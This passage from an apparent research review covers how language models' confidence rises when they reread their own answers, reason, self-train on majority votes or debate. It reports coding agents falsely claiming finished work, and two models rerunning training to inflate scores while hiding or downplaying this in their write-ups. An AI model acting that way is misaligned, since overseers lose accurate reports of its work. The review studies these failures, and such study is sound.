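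The extra confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right. The four options exclude one another, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the sum came to between 135% and 243% for answers from the user and between 198% and 315% for answers under the model's own name. Models were overconfident either way, and more so about "their" answers. A model that mainly wanted to please the user would have shown the opposite pattern. (Presenting a model's answer as somebody else's is also a possible remedy, which a later section takes up.)

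Unlike the experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, this study compares two labels at one moment and does not follow a model's confidence over time, so some of the gap could reflect extra doubt about users' answers. The wording also changed along with the label, at least in the percentage version, which asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The gap varied widely. For Llama 3.1 70B the stated percentage was only 1.5 points higher, while for Qwen3 30B the verbal rating rose by 46. Still, the study shows that the bias is not confined to token probabilities or to models from 2024 and early 2025.

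### Asking for more detail

In ordinary use, people usually ask a model to continue from its earlier answer and rarely ask it to pick the same option again. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested the preregistered prediction that a model becomes more confident as it builds on its own answer.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researcher asked each question, then sent four follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", keeping the whole conversation in context. In a control condition, the researcher asked the same question five times in separate conversations.

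The prediction failed. Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032, a statistically significant change. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.001, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

This is only weak evidence against a confidence spiral in current models, because the experiment had little chance of detecting one. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the rereading condition, split evenly among factual, technical and open-ended questions. On the factual and technical questions, the models began at 98% to 100% confidence, so their confidence could hardly rise. All the change came from just five open-ended questions per model, on which Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to 78% and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6 points.

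The follow-ups may not have been neutral either. One asked the model what it was most and least confident about, which invites it to list weaknesses. The paper also attributes its confidence figures to this prompt, but each conversation contained the prompt only once, at a random position, so it is unclear how the study obtained figures for both the first and fifth turns.

The calibration results are harder to accept. In the control condition, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 on the first repetition to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that rereading prevents. But each repetition was a separate conversation with no memory of the others, so the model could not have learned anything between them. A fall of that size almost certainly comes from how the study collected or scored the answers.

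The scoring of open-ended questions may explain Gemini's two calibration errors. Five of the questions, a third of the total, were open-ended and had no single correct answer. If all five were scored as wrong and the rest as right, while the model stated nearly 100% confidence throughout, the calibration error would be about 0.333. If the five were scored as right the next time, the error would drop to almost zero. Gemini's two values are close to these.

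The rereading condition has the same problem. The paper describes Gemini's error there as flat at about 0.333, but its full results give 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333 over the five turns. GPT-5.2's error was 0.059 at the fourth turn and 0.629 at the fifth. A real loss of calibration would be unlikely to nearly disappear at one turn and be about ten times larger at the next. The figures for stated confidence do not depend on the scoring, so this objection does not apply to them. They suggest that asking a model to elaborate does not reliably raise its confidence, at least over five turns.

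### Answering again with everything in view

The sharpest rise comes from a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B-IT, an eight-billion-parameter model, 200 problems from MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about pictures. After the model reasoned and answered, they asked it to reason further and answer again, for several rounds, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in context.

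Welch and colleagues tracked the sum of the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain of every token and negative otherwise. The sum was clearly below zero in the first round, but after a single round it was close to zero and stayed there, so the model appeared almost perfectly confident. According to Welch and colleagues, the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate. They present this as a toy experiment, with one model and no accuracy figures for each round.

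Their main experiments show that such confidence comes from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The reasoning usually settles on a conclusion before the answer appears, so the answer is easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not it is right. In one example, the model misread a 2-inch length in an image as 3 inches, and the probability of "3" climbed as the reasoning approached that conclusion. On MathVista, confidence in the coming answer grew at nearly the same rate whether the reasoning ended in a right or wrong answer.

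To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, blanking out the answer raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.200, probably because mathematical reasoning can imply an answer without stating it.

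Reasoning did not systematically raise confidence when Welch and colleagues measured it in other ways, by asking the model whether its answer was correct or by counting how many of ten samples agreed. However, those tests covered a single round of reasoning, and each of the ten samples reasoned from scratch, unlike samples from an agent that has already read its own notes.

### Predictable movement during reasoning

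A chain of reasoning is itself a kind of rereading, because the model writes each step with all the earlier steps in front of it. He and colleagues looked in this process for the predictable movement that the martingale property rules out. Their Martingale Score comes from a regression over many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change that follows and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line does not explain. The score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. For a rational reasoner it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs which start higher tend to gain more, or lose less, than beliefs which start lower. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

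They applied the score to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains:

- questions about future events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket;
- disputed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against them;
- decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

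With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had a positive score. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These averages are small, but they apply to each step. If the score stayed the same for ten steps, two beliefs that began 10 points apart would end about 14 points apart at the forecasting average and about 27 at the average for opinions.

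Instructions changed the average score only slightly. It was 0.072 when the prompt told models to consider that they might be wrong, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when the prompt told them to argue only for their existing view. Despite its higher average, that last prompt also produced the only three negative scores, all in the paper decisions. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models with extensive training in reasoning, showed clearly less entrenchment than the others.

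For forecasting, He and colleagues compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those around 0.04 did worse. This correlation across set-ups held after controlling for differences between models, prompts and styles of reasoning, but poor reasoning could still cause both the entrenchment and the bad forecasts. The researchers did not establish a similar link for paper decisions, perhaps because such decisions are noisy.

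The score does not detect a uniform rise in confidence, an error that matters for confidence spirals. If every belief rose by five points at every step, the constant $\beta_0$ would absorb the rise and the score would be zero, although the movement would be perfectly predictable. A positive slope also does not prove that confidence rose overall, because the slope would be positive if all beliefs fell and the lowest fell most.

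Another difficulty is that the beliefs came from a second model, usually GPT-4o. He et al. gave this judge each chain of reasoning and asked it to fill in a probability after each step, giving its own assessment as an independent observer. The judge also supplied the starting belief. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, which may differ from how confident the reasoning model was.

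Random mistakes by the judge would pull the slope down, because when the starting belief is rated too high, the next change looks too low. But a systematic mistake could make the slope positive even for a perfectly rational reasoner. The judge received the whole chain at once, with an instruction to rate each step only by what came before it. If the ending still influenced its early ratings, the starting beliefs would lean towards the final ones. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This shows that the judges agree on the level of belief, but it does not rule out hindsight, since the ending may have influenced the other judges too.

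### Why the results differ

Four of these studies compare confidence directly, but they differ in what they had the model do and how they measured its confidence.

| Study | What the model did | Measure | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Chose again after seeing its answer | Token probability | Up 14 to 21 points |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Rated an answer under its own name | P(True), percentage or words | 8 to 27 points above the same answer from a user |
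| Welch and colleagues | Reasoned and answered again | Token probability | Near certainty after one round |
| Harshavardhan | Explained its answer further | Stated probability | Down 3 points to up 1 |

The choice of measure explains part of the pattern. The rise in the repeated-answering experiment may reflect little more than an answer becoming more predictable once it is in the context. Predictability cannot fully explain the latitude experiment, because the same visible letter had no comparable effect on switching when the prompt attributed it to another model. In the experiment with two labels, stated percentages rose too.

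GPT-5.2 allows a more direct comparison because two of the studies tested it and measured confidence as a number the model stated. Its confidence was 11.2 points higher for answers under its own name but rose by only 0.7 points over five turns of elaboration. Since both results use the same measure, the measure cannot explain the difference between them.

The results probably differ in large part because confidence had more room to rise in some experiments than in others. Most of the inserted answers were wrong, so a sensible starting confidence in them was low. In the elaboration study, most answers started at 98% confidence or above. The latitude questions fell between these extremes because the researchers had adjusted their difficulty so that models would be right about three quarters of the time. A confidence spiral is most likely to appear on such intermediate questions, where an agent's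 notes would also matter most.

The request may also affect confidence. A model asked to choose again can repeat its earlier answer, while a model asked to explain more has to write new text, which may include qualifications, exceptions and reasons for doubt. This would fit the fall in Claude's confidence on open-ended questions, but no experiment here varied the request while keeping the model, the questions and the measure the same.

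These results concern only one part of the loop. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its answer only once, and did not show how confident it had been. The repeated-answering experiment ran for several rounds, but token probabilities reached the ceiling after the first. Neither design could show whether restating an answer more firmly raises confidence further. It is also unclear how far the bias extends to notes. An agent usually reads its notes as the contents of a file, which arrive through the same channel as a web page or a search result, and not as something it said earlier in the conversation. If the bias depends on the model recognizing the answer as its own, a note that begins "I concluded that" might raise its confidence more than the same note without those words.

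## Experiments in which unchecked outputs carry over into long tasks and training

An agent on a long task may reread hundreds of its own earlier outputs, and some of them will be wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They call this effect self-conditioning.

### Errors in the history of a task

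The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and answer with the new total. All except the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, but within 15 turns more than half the runs of Qwen3 32B, the best model in the main test, contained a mistake.

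Even a model that gets each turn right 99% of the time has only a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model had wrongly written 45 and the next number was 12, then 57 counted as correct. The models' scores on this measure fell as the task went on, whereas a constant error rate would have kept them level.

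Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, the researchers filled the model's earlier turns with answers, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further loss when the history includes errors comes from those errors, because its length is the same.

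Task length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect after a correct history, so greater size largely removed the effect of length. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that size doesn't help here because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text. After a transcript full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In a similar kind of imitation, the models stopped writing out their reasoning when the researchers deleted it from earlier turns. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*,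 by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), had already described how one false statement by a model can lead to more.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. When Sinha and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. That training may have steered the models toward correct results rather than likely continuations. It may also help that the system removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Planted errors still lowered the accuracy of an ordinary model that was told to reason step by step.

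To see whether this happens outside a synthetic task, the researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

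The study measured only accuracy, and confidence could have risen or fallen. A model that continues a pattern of wrong sums might spread its probability over many wrong totals, becoming less confident as it becomes less accurate. Self-conditioning is therefore evidence that unchecked errors lead to more errors, but not that agents become more confident in them.

### Confidence in a crowded context

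The protection that reasoning gives may weaken in long contexts, because models then reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone and after long irrelevant passages from Shakespeare's plays. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned about half as much with the added text, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning shrank by 12% before the first candidate answer and by 36% after it, so the model mainly cut the part in which it would normally check its answer.

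This study did measure confidence. The researchers took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the solution. It gave the highest possible rating in 62.0% of cases when shown only the problem and the reasoning, in 68.0% when 128 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem, and in 90.4% when 16,000 tokens did. The reasoning was identical each time.

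An agent's confidence may therefore rise during a long run even if it never rereads its claims. If agents are more confident after a hundred messages, researchers need a control with the same length of unrelated text before they can attribute the rise to what the messages claimed.

### How agents rate their own finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured confidence before, during and after 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can make changes across several files of a real software project. A second instance of the agent's model predicted the chance of success. It received the task and the existing code before the work began, a record of the steps so far during the work, and the finished change to the code (the patch) afterwards. The table gives the average predictions.

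| Model | Before | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models were far too confident about finished patches, and their ratings barely separated successful patches from failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed patch, the successful one had the higher rating only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

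However, confidence fell as the record of the work grew longer, so these figures do not describe a confidence spiral. Claude's confidence ended up below its actual success rate. Ratings fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so the drop was a poor guide to whether a run would succeed.

The finished patch then received a much higher rating than the nearly finished work. The rater of the patch saw none of the failed attempts behind it, which fits the worry that a conclusion looks more certain without the record of how an agent reached it. But the ratings could also differ because a job that is three quarters done looks less promising than a complete one, or because the prompt for rating the unfinished work asked about signs of confusion.

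The raters may not have been favouring their own work either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues describe GPT's ratings as self-preference, but GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so a difference in quality could explain much of the gap. The prompt asked for a review of a "proposed patch" without saying that the rater had written it, so the choice-supportive bias described in the previous section may have had little effect.

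In Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, five models each read the transcript of their own run, up to the last action, and rated whether it had succeeded. The P(True) self-rating ranked a successful run above a failed one in 75% to 85% of comparisons on a set of function-calling tasks, but in 23% to 66% on airline customer service. The airline estimates are rough because there were only 50 tasks. The calibration error of the self-ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across models and tasks. These figures do not show how much of the error was overconfidence.

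Smaller agents can start out poor at predicting whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.42 for a seven-billion-parameter agent before any training to improve its calibration. The confidence the agent stated at each step predicted success little better than chance.

### What agents write about their work

An agent's final report often becomes the next agent's input, so its wording matters as much as any probability it states. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. One agent reported that the web-research tool it had built was validated and that all citations resolved,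 one round after a judge had found no matching citations.

Most of the unfaithful claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also exaggerate success (235, or 69.3%). In 56 of these, an agent inferred that something worked from an intermediate result or a limited check. In another case, an agent's code passed 225 tests, and the agent uploaded it and reported "Done". The tests verified the code but not the upload, which went to the wrong branch, so the proposed change that the agent was supposed to update never received the code.

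Neither study measured confidence, and an agent can overstate a result without believing it. The research group Epoch AI found a clear case, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human invention's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

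Both models nevertheless reported better results than their own evidence supported. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out entirely. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

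If the next agent receives only the write-up, it doesn't see the doubts in the transcript, so a confident report can start a spiral even when its author was not overconfident.

The habit may come from training. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward work that appears complete without reliably distinguishing it from work that is. That reward comes from outside the model, while other methods let the model supply its own.

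### Training a model on its own majority answer

In the experiments so far, the unchecked outputs remained in the context, and a fresh session without them would remove their influence. Training can build them into the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally compares a model's answers with known solutions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known solution with whatever answer the model itself gave most often. One training step works like this:

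1. The training program picks 16 questions and has the model answer each one 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each question it finds the most common answer. Suppose that 14 of the 32 attempts at one question give 12, another 10 give 15, and the other eight are scattered.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ended in 12 and a reward of 0 to all the others.
4. It compares each reward with the average for that question, here 14/32 or about 0.44. The attempts that gave 12 are 0.56 above the average, and the others are 0.44 below it.
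5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the attempts above the average become more probable and those below it less probable.

The next time the model is given this question, it is likely to answer 12 more often and give 12 a larger margin in the vote. This can happen even if 12 is wrong, because the procedure doesn't check whether answers are correct.

Agreement among repeated samples is one measure of confidence, so this procedure directly rewards the model for becoming more confident. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. This predictable rise also violates the martingale property.

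Accuracy can still improve, because the most common answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose that, on each of 100 questions, a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time. That answer is right on 60 questions. On the other 40 it is wrong, and the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. A single attempt is then right 44% of the time (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%). If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%.

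The model has become more accurate but much worse calibrated. Its confidence in its favourite answers rose from 60% to 100% during training, while the share of them that are right stayed at 60%. On the 40 questions where its favourite is wrong, it has also stopped producing the right answers it used to find. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would miss both problems.

### Early gains and later collapse

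Shafayat and colleagues saw large early gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as the original model. On two of the three sets, training on majority answers worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward for agreement jumped. The model agreed with itself almost perfectly while getting the problems wrong. Its outputs had turned into near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse. The researchers measured accuracy and agreement but not stated confidence.

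In the example with 100 questions, by contrast, training raised accuracy from 44% to 60% because the model settled on an answer to each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so it can learn the shortcut of giving the same answer to every question, which earns the full reward each time.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that, after 846 steps of training on majority answers, answered 0 both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about the speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, before it replaced them with 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward. Measured by agreement among samples, its confidence would be 100%, but its reasoning supported a different answer to each question. The model had become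 more consistent, but it would be misleading to call this a stronger belief in the answer.

Another experiment suggests that feedback between answers and training caused the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model choose its majority answers once, before training, and then trained against that fixed list. These answers were also unchecked, but training stayed stable and the gains were comparable. The model's latest outputs no longer determined which answers were rewarded in the next round, so the shortcut no longer earned reward.

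The number of questions also matters. Zuo and colleagues (2025) developed test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own majority answers to the test questions before giving its final answers. Shafayat and colleagues tried the same approach on a competition with only 30 questions. For nearly every question, the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, yet its accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the votes soon became unanimous, which stopped the learning because no attempt is above average when all 32 earn a reward of 1. The model was then fully confident in its majority answers, including any that were wrong.

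*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-answer training sharply reduced the accuracy of majority answers in three more models. A variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. All the models in these collapse experiments belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so it is uncertain whether, or how soon, other models would collapse.

The source of the early gains is also uncertain. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without outside answers works. Accuracy can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, or because test questions were already in the model's training data. A rise in accuracy alone therefore does not prove that the model learned anything from the majority answers.

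### Rewards for certainty and for consensus

A program can also reward a model for being certain within a single answer, by giving a higher reward when the model's token probabilities concentrate on fewer options. This needs no vote but has the same weakness as voting, because a model can be certain of a wrong token. In *Co-rewarding*, such a reward led to test scores similar to those from majority voting. These scores measure accuracy, but not how well the models' increased certainty matched it.

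The agreement can also come from several models. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate each question until they agreed or ran out of rounds. The researchers then trained one model to reproduce the group's answer, and the trained model replaced its earlier version in the next set of debates. After one round of training, accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered mathematics problems, rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points across six models.

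Models with fewer than three billion parameters lost accuracy after a second round. The loss coincided with a large drift from the original model, and sampling with less randomness recovered up to 76% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the results do not show whether the models also became more confident.

This kind of training depends on how the agents reach their consensus. When Srivastava and colleagues used a standard debate prompt, agents, especially smaller models, often gave up correct answers for wrong ones that another agent had stated confidently. Training on the resulting consensus would reward the model for repeating the mistake.

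## Experiments on confidence in debates between models

Other researchers, unlike Srivastava and colleagues, have recorded how sure agents were before, during and after a debate. A debate differs from rereading one's own notes because the model also reads objections, which should lower its confidence at least some of the time.

### Bets on winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market instead of each running its own carbon tax. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate had opening, rebuttal and closing rounds. Both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, so a debater had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one. After each speech, each debater placed a private bet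 from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet.

This design can reveal overconfidence without a judgment of who deserved to win. Exactly one side wins each debate, so if both debaters read the same transcript and judge their chances correctly, their bets add up to 100%, such as 70% and 30%. In a particular debate, the bets can add up to more or less than 100% if the sides have seen different speeches. Over many debates, however, calibrated bets must average 50%, because half of all debaters win.

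Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups.

| Opponent | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates with both closing bets above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

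When different models debated, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 146% after the opening speeches and 167% at the end. Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. A model might have had reason to think itself better than a different model, but this can't explain the rise between copies, because the prompt described each debater's opponent as equally competent.

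If the bets were calibrated, both sides could not have bet above 75% in 61.7% of debates. Suppose both sides bet that high in a share $q$ of debates. Each of those debates produces one losing high bet. In the remaining debates at most one side bets high, so there are at most $1 + q$ high bets per debate, and calibrated debaters lose fewer than a quarter of them. Therefore $q < (1+q)/4$, so $q < 1/3$. Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be this confident, which is too strong for a single debate, since neither side had seen the other's latest speech when it bet.

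Confidence rose in many models, but not all. Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose from 67.5% to 88.3% against other models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4% to 64.0%.

About half of the rise from 50.0% to 57.1% among models that knew the odds comes from two models that opened well below 50%, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 36.3% to 53.9%, which is mostly a correction toward 50%, and Qwen-Max went from 43.3% to 61.7%. The other eight models rose from about 52.6% to 56.9% on average, and two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, opened and closed at about 50%. Stating the odds therefore removed most but not quite all of the overconfidence.

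### What a bet on winning measures

These debates nearly fit the definition of a confidence spiral. The bets rose over repeated rounds, but accuracy could not have risen, because half the debaters lose however long they argue. Each round added new arguments, but these cannot have favoured both sides on average. It is hard to tell, though, what the rising bets represent.

The researchers assigned the sides and told each debater to argue for its own. The rebuttal had to include a part called "Why We Prevail" and a part called "Why We Win", so the debater wrote reasons for its own victory just before it bet. It may then have double-counted those reasons as evidence, or it may have stayed in the role of an advocate. When the prompt told debaters to also consider why their opponent might win, the rise in confidence in debates between copies of the same model shrank to 3.1 points, from 67.0% to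 70.1%. Both explanations predict this smaller rise, so the result does not show which is right.

The speaking order meant that each debater had read more of its own speeches than its opponent's when it bet, but this does not explain why the bets rose. At the opening bet, the debater had read only its own speech. By the closing bet, it had read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's, so the transcript became more balanced as the bets rose.

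A bet on winning also differs from a belief about a fact, because a debater could expect to win with a case it would otherwise reject. The prompts asked models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, and under the payoff rules that Prasad and Nguyen describe, betting one's true probability does not maximize winnings. Still, the bets don't seem to have been bluffs. In the debates between different models, a separate model compared the bets with the private explanations, and where an explanation contained a number, the bet matched it in about nine cases out of ten.

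It is uncertain who won the debates. A panel of AI judges agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of them and favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7%, so the researchers did not use its verdicts for their main findings. The finding that debaters were overconfident on average still holds, but it is impossible to say whether the more confident debaters won more often.

The models date from early 2025 and argued only six motions, so the size of the rise in confidence may not apply to current models. It may apply even less to an agent with no side to defend, such as the one judging the delivery.

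### Discussions of questions with right answers

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working together to find a correct answer. The 7,300 tasks came from eight datasets, covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming, general knowledge and questions that require facts from several documents. Most groups had three, five or seven agents, built on open models from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120b.

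In most non-programming tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it read the other agents' previous answers, confidence scores and explanations before answering again. The discussion ended when the agents agreed or after at most five rounds, and a moderator chose the answer if they still disagreed. Of the 3,543 discussions that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and these failed discussions form the main corpus.

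Stated confidence rose by 10.49 points between the first and last rounds in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points in those that ended with a correct one. Pitre and colleagues report the final confidence levels, and subtracting the rises from these gives approximate starting levels.

| Outcome | Starting confidence | Final confidence | Rise | Share of the distance to 100 covered |
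|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 | 45% |
| Wrong | 78.9 | 89.3 | 10.5 | 50% |

The agents in wrong discussions started 8.7 points lower, so they had more room to rise, and the two groups rose by similar amounts relative to that room. The figures therefore give little reason to think that being wrong makes agents gain confidence faster. But confidence became a poorer guide to whether the answer was right, since the gap in confidence between right and wrong discussions shrank to 3.8 points. Agents that ended up with a wrong answer were almost 90% confident in it.

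Some of the rise in confidence may have been justified, because the groups also became more accurate. In four of the datasets (finance, general knowledge and the two that draw on several documents), the final answer was right 11 to 20 percentage points more often than the first-round majority answer. On the ethics questions, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. In the medical dataset, the first-round majority was right in only 7% of discussions, which is worse than random guessing would normally do on multiple-choice questions, so many agents had probably not given a usable answer yet. An agent that moves from "unknown" to a definite answer would naturally report more confidence, and Pitre and colleagues found at least one "unknown" in 46.3% of discussions.

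Agents also became more confident after they switched answers, by 10.56 points in discussions that ended on the correct answer and 7.42 in those that ended on a wrong one. Choice-supportive bias does not explain this rise, because the agents had abandoned their earlier answers. They might have read a good argument, or treated the other agents' agreement as evidence. Agents that switched were probably less sure to begin with, which would leave more room for their confidence to rise. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

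### The second round

Pitre and colleagues had language models label the errors in each failed discussion, and checked the labels against those of human annotators on 200 discussions. The number of errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first read one another's outputs. In that round, mistakes in reasoning and in framing the question gave way to mistakes in how the group reached agreement. In later rounds, the errors were increasingly failures to correct earlier mistakes.

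Part of this sequence follows from the procedure, because agents must see each other's answers before they can converge too early, and someone must make an error before anyone can fail to correct it. Errors may also have fallen after the second round because many discussions had already ended.

The most common specific failures were "persistent wrong framing", in which agents kept a mistaken reading of the question after someone had corrected it (62.1% of failed discussions), and premature consensus, in which they agreed without checking the answer independently (59.6%). In the subtype of premature consensus closest to a confidence spiral, agents agreed because others did, became more confident through mutual reinforcement, or treated the agreement as evidence. Of the failed discussions, 32.8% were labeled with this subtype. Pitre and colleagues do not report whether confidence rose more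 in these discussions than in the rest.

They also labelled 500 discussions that ended with the correct answer, drawn from the six non-programming datasets. Errors were common in these too, with at least one in 91.2%. The table compares how many discussions contained each type of error.

| Type of error | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
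| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to correct | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made as many reasoning errors as failed ones but corrected them more often. This difference is partly circular, because a discussion that ends wrong has almost by definition failed to correct its error. The labelling also weakens the comparison, since the labelling model's prompt assumed a failure for the failed discussions but did not reveal how the successful ones had ended. Premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failed discussions. That comparison is less circular, because a group can agree too early and still be right.

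### Confidence without the other agents

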